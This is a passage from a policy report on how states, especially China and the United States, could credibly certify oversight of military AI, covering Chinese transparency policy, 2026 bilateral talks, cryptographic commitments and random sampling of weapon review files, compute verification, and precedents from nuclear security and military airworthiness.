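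The main Chinese text on military AI in general is a position paper from December 2021. It urges states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and not to use AI to start wars or pursue hegemony. It also advises them to keep weapons under human control, train operators, hold people accountable, manage systems according to their type and level of risk, and avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. Much of this resembles the Political Declaration that the United States presented 14 months later. But the paper doesn't describe how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) does any of these things.

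Later texts add little. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is mostly about civilian AI, but it asks major countries in particular to be prudent and responsible with military AI. China sent its views to the UN Secretary-General for his reports on autonomous weapons in 2024 and military AI in 2025. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 repeated the main principles.

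*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) finds that the United States, Britain and India have all adopted AI principles for their own forces, while China has not formalised any and its position paper is more generic. The paper also notes that since 2022 China has required companies to register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. China therefore has experience running a disclosure scheme for software, but it has announced nothing similar for the PLA.

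### Openness about intentions

At meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chinese diplomats have argued that nuclear states should above all be open about their intentions and policies. China's main example is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China doesn't publish how many warheads it has or where they are, and it argues that demands for transparency must take account of each country's security.

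The reasoning makes most sense for a small arsenal. Suppose a state has 20 missiles and its rival has located all of them. If the state has published the total, the rival knows that destroying those 20 would disarm the state. If the total is secret, the rival has to allow for a few missiles it hasn't found, and may decide that an attack is too risky. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, analysed this kind of deterrence in a 2013 article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*. A state with hundreds of missiles loses much less by publishing, and a strong state can even gain, because showing its weapons helps to deter others. Equal disclosure would therefore hurt the weaker side more.

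But a rival can't check intentions, and they can change much faster than arsenals. By American estimates, China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and was building more, so the argument from weakness is becoming somewhat less convincing. Even talks about intentions depend on politics, and in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

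Chinese officials have applied only half of this argument to AI. In their papers, they ask governments to state peaceful intentions and discuss policy, but in the main ones they don't claim that a weaker country may keep its military AI secret. Foreign analysts infer that claim from China's nuclear policy and from how little China publishes. The inference is plausible, but China's relative weakness is harder to judge in AI than in nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026). Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues expect the chip bottleneck to be temporary (*AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student report commissioned by UNIDIR, 2026). China is also the world's leading maker of commercial drones.

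Even if China is weaker, the argument justifies less secrecy than China practises. An enemy could exploit details of capability, such as which images a targeting model misreads. But the name of the office that can reject a weapon is a matter of policy and of little use to an enemy, so by its own standard Beijing should be fairly willing to publish it.

### Oversight inside the People's Liberation Army

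The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission's Equipment Development Department manages weapons development and testing. Civilian law leaves military matters to the commission. For instance, the Data Security Law of 2021 has the commission write separate rules for military data.

China's most relevant announced rules cover the testing of military equipment and took effect in February 2022. State media described three stages: performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The rules were meant to suit the trend towards "intelligent" equipment. However, China has published only a summary, which doesn't specify who must approve a weapon that selects its own targets. Like Britain, France and Russia, China must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions,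 but it has not published a procedure for doing so.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for military AI | Public, written for its own forces | Public, written for all states |
| Approval of autonomous weapons | Public directive naming the officials | No public rule |
| Weapons testing | Public policies and a named test office | Public summary of the 2022 rules |
| Legal review of weapons | Public policy, individual reviews mostly secret | Treaty duty, no public procedure |
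| Waivers | Reported to Congress | Nothing public |
| Independent audits of military AI | Some public | None public |

Chinese military journals offer a partial view of what happens in practice. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 articles that Chinese defence experts had published between 2017 and 2022. Many of the experts doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war. They worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and some feared that AI could escalate a conflict. They were probably not writing to reassure foreigners, but academics and engineers have reason to stress problems that their own research might solve. Their articles also don't establish what rules a commander follows.

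The Party has its own reason to want human control, because a weapon that starts a fight without orders would threaten its absolute authority over the army. But the desire for speed works against human control. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told the US broadcaster VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

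Outsiders also know little about which systems these rules would have to cover. Grantland and colleagues describe Chinese research on coordinating swarms of drones and ground robots, and a combat vehicle from the state arms company Norinco that uses an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also quote a 2020 Brookings report by Elsa Kania, which found that outsiders could not be confident whether China had fielded more autonomous weapons. China has published little since then that would settle the question.

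Written rules may not reveal much about actual practice. Li Shangfu ran the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. The Party expelled him in 2024 for corruption, including bribery. By the end of January 2026, five of the seven people who had sat on the Central Military Commission in 2022, including Li, had been expelled or were under investigation. A certificate from the department in 2021 could have described its testing rules accurately while its director was taking bribes. Corruption in weapons buying would give a rival good reason to ask whether anyone had faked a test, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

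### China's choices at summits and the UN

China endorsed the text from the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the more specific texts from Seoul and A Coruña. Their content alone may not fully explain this, since the Seoul text called for human control over nuclear decisions, and two months later Xi affirmed a narrower version of that principle with President Biden. China may have objected to the wider wording, or preferred a direct deal with Washington to a text that American allies had drafted.

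China's UN votes also vary. In December 2025 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. According to Bruun and colleagues, the resolution urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China says it supports a binding treaty on unacceptable autonomous weapons when conditions are right, so abstaining let it avoid either opposing a treaty or rushing into one. China presumably voted for the resolution on military AI in general adopted the same day.

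China is more willing than the United States or Russia to let the UN discuss military AI. But it has not had to describe its oversight of military AI in those discussions or in its reports to the UN on arms exports. A certificate would require such a description, and China might well accept one only if the wording were as general as that of its position papers.

### The 2026 talks with the United States

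China and the United States don't agree on when their current AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry reported a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the "next round" in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November. The US administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

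The agenda that officials described before the US-China AI talks did not include military AI. In September, Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reported. On 10 November he added methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

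Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the US government may count it as the November round. By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate session.

By the American account, the presidents did discuss military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in three ways in that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

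These are quite different promises. If a general orders an attack and releases 50 drones that choose their own targets, the third version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first would seem to require a human in each drone's decision to fire, which is stricter than Directive 3000.09. According to VOA, no written statement from the summit contains the agreement, so nobody can look up which version the presidents meant.

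The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention the military. China may agree with Bessent's version and have chosen not to publicise it. But if the PLA deployed a weapon that broke the agreement, Beijing could say it had never made such a promise.

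The choice of officials may also limit what the talks can reveal. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, with the US Treasury in a leading role, while the two militaries have separate channels. The militaries met on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) does not mention AI in connection with either meeting. The officers at those meetings would be better placed than trade officials to explain what a PLA drone does when it loses contact. Xi and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which might include the military AI agreement. They were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

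### Missing rules or secret rules

China's silence could mean that the PLA has no real rules on autonomous weapons, or that it has rules and keeps them secret. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Experts were still complaining in the journals about inadequate testing in 2022. China also tends to announce military regulations by title and date even when it withholds the text, as it did with the testing rules, and it could have announced a rule on autonomous weapons in the same way without revealing any system.

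There is also good evidence that China has rules it does not disclose. The PLA is secretive about most things, including matters on which it certainly has rules. Its general procedures for testing equipment presumably apply to an armed drone whether or not they mention AI. The Party fears losing control of its forces, so someone probably reviews such weapons. Most likely, general testing rules are in force and specific rules on AI are incomplete, new or secret.

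A rival can learn more from China's refusal to disclose basic facts about a rule than from its refusal to disclose test results, because secrecy is less likely to explain the first refusal. Invented percentages can illustrate this. Suppose a rival thinks China is equally likely to have rules or to have none. If the rival asks for test results, China would almost certainly refuse either way. If the chance of refusal is 95% without rules and 90% with them, a refusal raises the rival's estimate that there are no rules from 50% to only about 51%. If the rival instead asks for a rule's title, date and issuing office, China might fail to answer 90% of the time if it has no rules, but only 45% of the time if it has them. A failure to answer would then raise the estimate to 67%.

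A government without rules could write some after receiving the request, but older documents would help to expose this. If the PLA had required a human control function since 2023, its contracts, training manuals and examinations from that year should mention it. Some of this evidence may already be available. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by researchers at Bresnick's centre, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in PLA purchasing records from 2020. References to a common safety standard in later tenders would suggest that the standard exists and that suppliers have to meet it. A lack of such references would be weaker evidence that no standard exists, since the most sensitive tenders are secret.

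None of these documents would show whether officers follow the rules. To judge that, a rival would want to know about a system the PLA had rejected or a test it had ordered a manufacturer to repeat. Beijing would find such cases much harder to disclose, partly because it would have to admit a failure.

### How American rules look from China

China has its own reasons to doubt an American certificate. Its analysts can see that Washington cancelled its 2024 framework for national security AI after 19 months, and that the Pentagon now seeks models without restrictions on lawful military use. The United States discloses more, but much of that information concerns safeguards the government has since removed or weakened.

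Chinese officials have used these changes to criticise Washington. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, the Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against unrestricted military use of AI. He said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could lead to a future like the one in *The Terminator*. The warning was partly propaganda from a government that doesn't publish its own limits, but it also matches the 2021 position paper's concern that a country with better AI will use it to dominate others.

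American statements about the talks can feed that concern. The Straits Times reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, though he insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. A Chinese analyst could fully believe an American certificate about testing and still conclude that the United States was seeking the military advantage Beijing fears.

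The United States can't see China's rules, while China can see the American rules but can't be sure they will last. China could publish the titles and dates of its rules in exchange for prompt notice when the United States changes its own, and neither military would have to reveal how well its weapons work.

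## Evidence a state could show without revealing capabilities

A state can publish the titles and dates of its rules without revealing much, but it could still ignore those rules. For a certificate to be more than an unsupported claim, it needs evidence that would be hard to produce without real oversight. States with real oversight must also be able to disclose that evidence without giving up too much security.

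### Nine kinds of evidence, ranked

The table ranks nine kinds of evidence by how much a rival would learn relative to how much secrecy the state would give up. The order is a judgment and would change somewhat for a very open or very closed state.

| Rank | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaks | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redacted review files that others choose at random | Officials reviewed particular weapons by a certain date | Roughly how many weapons exist, and the pace of work | Write false files in advance, or leave weapons off the list |
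| 2 | Audit by a legislature or trusted third state | Somebody outside the ministry compared records with practice | Little to the rival, much to the auditor | Restrict access, or pick a friendly auditor |
| 3 | Names and powers of reviewers | A known office can refuse a weapon | Whom foreign spies should target | Appoint people who never refuse |
| 4 | Incident notices | The state investigates failures and admits some | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Report small failures and hide serious ones |
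| 5 | Published directives | Rules exist | Almost nothing | Ignore or secretly override the rules |
| 6 | Counts of reviews, refusals and waivers | Officials use their powers | Size of the weapons programme | Invent the numbers |
| 7 | Visits with shrouded equipment | One weapon obeyed certain commands that day | Range, behaviour and radio signals | Show a special version |
| 8 | Test methods without results | Staff know how to test | Conditions that nobody tested | Copy another army's methods |
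| 9 | Records of computing use | How a data centre spent its time | Size and timing of AI projects | Mislabel the work, or do it elsewhere |

An audit ranks high because the auditor can read secret files and publish only a conclusion, but it is hard to find an auditor whom both sides trust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* (2015) suggests a "trusted agent", a respected expert from the host state or one of its allies, for sites that foreigners cannot enter. Such an agent might satisfy the host's friends, but a rival would want someone with no ties to the host, and the host would worry that such a person might pass on its secrets.

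Incident notices make a state that reports its failures look worse than one that hides them. An agreement could reduce this problem by listing the events that every state must report, such as a drone crossing a border or ignoring an order to stop. Other states would notice some of these events themselves, so they could catch a state that failed to report one. A reporting state could withhold the technical cause until it had fixed the fault.

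A state can easily invent counts, but they are useful when checked against other evidence. If a state reports two waivers among 200 weapons, but others find waivers in three of the first 20 files they read, its count is false. The United States already reports such figures to Congress, so inventing different ones for foreigners would carry some risk.

An enemy could learn from what published test methods leave out. If the listed conditions include fog, dust and jamming but not snow, the enemy might decide to attack in winter.

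Shrouds have worked in arms control when inspectors could measure what mattered from outside, as when they used neutron detectors to identify banned intermediate-range missiles. A cover can hide a drone's camera, but the distance at which the drone turns towards a target may still reveal the camera's range. Inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron detector for software, because methods for reading a neural network's inner workings do not yet give conclusive results, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

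### Sealed review files

Redacted files are good evidence only if the state can't pick the best ones or rewrite them after learning which ones others want to see. A cryptographic commitment prevents both. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make another file with the same one.

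An exchange could work like this:

1. The state gives each of its AI weapons a number and puts the record of the weapon's review in a file.
2. The international body sends the state a random number. The state adds this to every file, along with a secret random number that is different for each file.
3. The state computes the fingerprint of each file and deposits the fingerprints with the body. It keeps the files.
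4. Months later, the state and the body draw some of the file numbers by lot, using a method that neither can control.
5. The state hands over those files with their secret numbers. The body computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the deposit.

A match shows that the file has not changed since the deposit. The body's random number shows that the state prepared the deposit after receiving that number, so the state can't pass off an old deposit as a new one. Without the secret numbers, a rival could guess the contents of a short, standard file by fingerprinting every likely version and seeing which one matched.

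Blacking out part of a file would change its fingerprint, so the state has to seal the sensitive parts separately. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) shows how to do this in layers, using the example of a possible freeze of North Korea's nuclear programme. The outer layer of each entry gives a site's type, location and status, along with the fingerprint of an inner layer that North Korea might open just before an inspection. For an AI weapon, the outer layer could contain the dates, the reviewing office and its decision, and the next layer could contain the test conditions. The results could be in a final layer that the state might never open.

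A 2005 report from the US National Academies discussed sealed declarations of whole stockpiles, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops the idea for individual warheads. Its scheme links successive commitments so that others can follow each warhead's record over time. For AI weapons, each software update could add a link, and a state could not later remove the record of an update that had failed its review. The scheme also combines an American and a Russian family of hash functions, so neither country has to trust the other's cryptography alone.

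The warhead scheme also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a sealed record satisfies a rule without opening it. A state might prove that the approval date in every file came before the date its forces received the weapon. However, the proof would cover only the recorded dates, and an official could have entered false ones.

### What a random sample would find

Suppose a state lists 200 systems and certifies that all of them passed review, but 10 skipped it. The body opens 20 files at random and leaves 180 closed. The chance that all 10 bad files are among the 180 is:

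(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The body would therefore find at least one bad file about 66% of the time. The chance depends heavily on how many systems skipped review:

| Files opened out of 200 | Chance of finding a skipped review if 10 systems skipped | Chance if one system skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 3% |
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% |

In the earlier example, a 25% chance of exposure was enough to deter a lie. With the same gain and penalty, opening six files would deter a government from skipping 10 reviews. The government would give up little secrecy and provide evidence that a certificate alone lacks. Deterring a single skipped review would require opening 50 files, which is a lot to ask of a defence ministry.

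These figures assume that a skipped review is obvious once somebody opens the file. A government that planned to lie would forge a review for each of the 10 systems before making its deposit. If readers recognised only half the forgeries, opening 20 files would expose at least one about 40% of the time. Commitment still helps, because the government has to finish all 10 forgeries before it knows which files others will open, and it can't correct one later if, for instance, a leaked diary shows that the reviewer was abroad on the day of the supposed meeting.

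Forgery would be harder still if the files grew over several years. *Responsible by Design* (2025), from the commission set up by the first REAIM summit (GC REAIM), argues that militaries should build legal and ethical compliance into AI from the earliest stage of development. A state that did so could deposit a new fingerprint of its files at each stage, so a forger would have to start inventing a weapon's history before knowing how its development would turn out.

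The deposit reveals almost nothing except the number of files. A state could hide the true number by adding blank files, but this would make skipped reviews harder to detect. With 100 blanks among 300 files, opening 20 would find at least one of the 10 skipped reviews only about half the time. The body would also learn more each year. If it opened a new random 20 of the same 200 files annually, it would have seen about 41% of them after five years. It might then be able to work out how quickly the state develops weapons, even if it never saw a test result.

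### Weapons left off the list

The government could cheat much more simply by leaving the 10 systems off the list. The body could then open every remaining file and find nothing wrong. Fingerprints can show that a list has not changed since the deposit, but not that it is complete.

Outsiders would have to learn of missing weapons in other ways, such as from a parade, a leak or a drone shot down in battle. A rival that learned of a weapon could then ask the state to open its file. A deposit would prevent the state from quickly writing a file and backdating it, so the state would have to admit that none existed or refuse to answer. If omitted weapons were as easy to notice as the others, a rival that identified 20 of the 200 systems would have the same 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10 omitted ones. In practice, a state would take most care to hide the weapons it had left out. The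 rival might also hesitate to ask, because asking would reveal what its spies had found.

An agreement could make omissions harder by requiring a file for every type of armed drone, missile and automatic gun, including those with no AI. To omit a weapon, a state would then have to hide the weapon itself, which is harder than hiding what its software does. A state could still lie in the file by describing an autonomous weapon as remotely controlled, but others could at least check that description against a captured weapon. This requirement would not help with targeting software that runs on an ordinary computer at headquarters.

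### Which verification techniques are ready

Researchers are also working on ways to check AI systems and computers directly. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 when various methods might be ready, and Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025. Both papers focus on large AI projects. The last column of the table applies their methods to a much smaller target, the software inside a drone or missile.

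| Method | Readiness | Use for a weapon's onboard software |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count AI chips and install cameras | Possible immediately, if the host allows access | Little, because a small model needs few chips |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Need little preparation, but effectiveness is uncertain | Good, if staff know about the weapon and can speak safely |
| Chips that report their own location | Need better protection against tampering | Little |
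| Secure devices beside chips that check their work | One version might take under two years to design and test | Little, unless engineers adapt them for weapons |
| Network taps and power sensors in data centres | Need more research and testing | Almost none |
| Tests of a model inside a protected chip | Basic versions near in 2024, but perhaps not secure against states | Some, if the tested model is the one in service |

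The methods closest to use depend more on people than on technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their government. Insiders were a good source in some of the historical cases and a poor one in others for the same reasons.

Methods for checking large AI projects work badly for weapons, and records of computing use are one example. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips do, and others check that the unaccounted chip time is too little for a forbidden project. Suppose a centre with 10,000 chips can account for 99% of its chip time in a 30-day month. The other 1% is 72,000 chip-hours, which would probably be far too little to train a leading AI model. But a small targeting model that needed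 eight chips for a week would use only 1,344 chip-hours, so the centre could train more than 50 such models in the unaccounted time.

These methods fit better where a military runs a large model in a data centre, for example to sort intelligence or plan operations. Inspectors could in principle connect a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, and check that data against the declared work. But both sides would have to trust the tap, and Baker and colleagues also want small, jointly secured computing centres to analyse what such devices record. The military would therefore have to let foreign equipment into some of its most sensitive buildings.

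Tests inside a protected chip come closest to showing a rival whether the version of a drone's AI that passed is the version in service. Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the model secret from the testers. They warn that the chips available in 2024 might not withstand a well-resourced government. They also think testing is at an early stage, so even a secure test might not establish whether a model is safe.

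To help show that its drones run the software that passed review, a state could deposit that software's fingerprint, and inspectors could later choose a drone at a base and check whether its software matches. But if the drone's own computer reports the fingerprint, a state could program it to give the expected answer while running something else. Reading the memory directly would be more reliable, but it might let the inspectors copy the software. Many chips can already refuse to start unapproved software, but a weapon's owner decides what to approve. Both sides would need a reading device that they trusted to calculate the fingerprint and reveal nothing else.

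Baker and colleagues caution that even if inspectors can use any of these methods to show that a state followed a technical rule, somebody still has to establish that the rule makes the system less dangerous.

### Military nuclear material

An AI agreement would leave out military systems, just as international standards for nuclear security leave out military material. At the end of 2014, the IAEA's security recommendations did not cover about 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, because it was outside civilian programmes, in places such as warheads, naval reactors and stores. The Nuclear Threat Initiative brought together former officials and other experts from six nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, to discuss how governments could reassure each other that this material was secure without revealing information that would help thieves.

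The group listed measures from which each state could choose. A state could publish its total stocks, the titles and unclassified parts of its security rules, details of staff training, and the lessons of past security failures. It could also invite peer reviewers and limit what they saw. The group wanted independent oversight, but accepted that the overseers could belong to the military if they were independent of whoever guarded the material and had the power to order corrections. A similar standard would suit a certificate on military AI, since few armed forces would let a civilian regulator approve their weapons.

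Just before the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, the United States issued something very close to a self-certificate. The White House stated that US standards for protecting military nuclear material "meet or exceed" the IAEA's recommendations for civilian material. Ratz and Roth (2016) praised this statement in *Addressing Military Nuclear Materials Beyond the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* and urged other countries to make the same one. The statement was more informative than a claim of "appropriate" security because anyone could read the IAEA's recommendations. Military AI has no civilian benchmark of comparable standing.

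But the statement was about standards, and practice can fall short of them. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which holds thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They spent almost an hour and a half inside before a guard arrested them. The Energy Department's inspector general published a report on the failures in equipment, communication and procedures that allowed this. Outsiders learned more about actual security from that investigation than they could have from a certificate.

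Few other governments followed the American example. Britain described some of its measures at the summit, and Pakistan said it had secured all its nuclear material but gave no supporting information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had also proposed a joint statement in which states would affirm the importance of securing military material and describe their own steps. Several refused to sign "even this modest statement", according to the group's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016). This is discouraging for certificates on military AI, because governments disclosed little even though every nuclear-armed state wants to keep bombs away from terrorists, and rivals have less in common when the subject is each other's weapons.

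### Recognising another country's military regulator

European armed forces have gone much further on aircraft safety. Each country regulates its own military aviation, so several regulators might each approve the same part for a shared aircraft. As defence budgets shrank, the cost of international programmes attracted more scrutiny, according to *Harmonising Military Airworthiness* (2015). In November 2008 the 26 participating members of the European Defence Agency set up a forum to bring their rules closer together.

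The Military Airworthiness Authorities Forum's *EMAD R Recognition Process* (2025) sets out a way for one regulator to judge whether it can rely on another. Its premise is that a regulator can't safely take another's work at face value. The regulator under review answers a long questionnaire about its legal powers, its inspections and how it certifies aircraft. The questions come from civil aviation manuals, so the benchmark for a military body is a civilian standard. Answers must include detailed evidence, not just a yes or no.

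The other country's officials study the answers, send questions and then visit. They list any safety goals the regulator has not met and decide whether they can tolerate the shortfall. If satisfied, they issue a certificate of recognition, so the regulator's state is not certifying itself.

The regulator must then report significant changes, such as a loss of independence or a large cut in staff, and the forum recommends a new review every four years. A similar rule for military AI would have required the regulator to report the cuts at the Pentagon's test office, which would not have appeared in an unchanged American certificate.

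Italy, Germany, Spain and Britain used this process in 2015 for the Typhoon fighter, which all four operate. *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016) describes how they exchanged completed questionnaires and then visited each other for three days at a time. Presentations filled almost all of the British team's visits abroad. Still, visitors to Britain raised an important conflict-of-interest question. Some British project staff could certify minor changes on the regulator's behalf, and the visitors asked how the regulator kept this role separate from pressure to deliver the aircraft. The four regulators signed certificates in January 2016, about a year after they began.

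Experience suggests that foreign officials can learn a lot about an oversight body without testing the equipment it approves. For military AI, they could ask who has the authority to reject a weapon, whether that person answers to the office that wants it, and what happens after a software update. Most of the answers would reveal little about what the weapon can do.

However, recognition is limited even between friendly states. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) requires the British project team responsible for the aircraft to assess another regulator's work, in consultation with the MAA, before using it. The visits also do not examine whether the other country's technical standards are adequate, which the forum estimates would take months instead of three or four days.

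The process also works among allies, who want to save money on shared aircraft and gain little by deceiving each other. NATO and the Five Eyes air forces (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have based their own versions on it, but their members are also allies or close partners. China and the United States could exchange similar questionnaires without arranging visits. Each would have a much more detailed account of the other's oversight, but would still have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the account was true.
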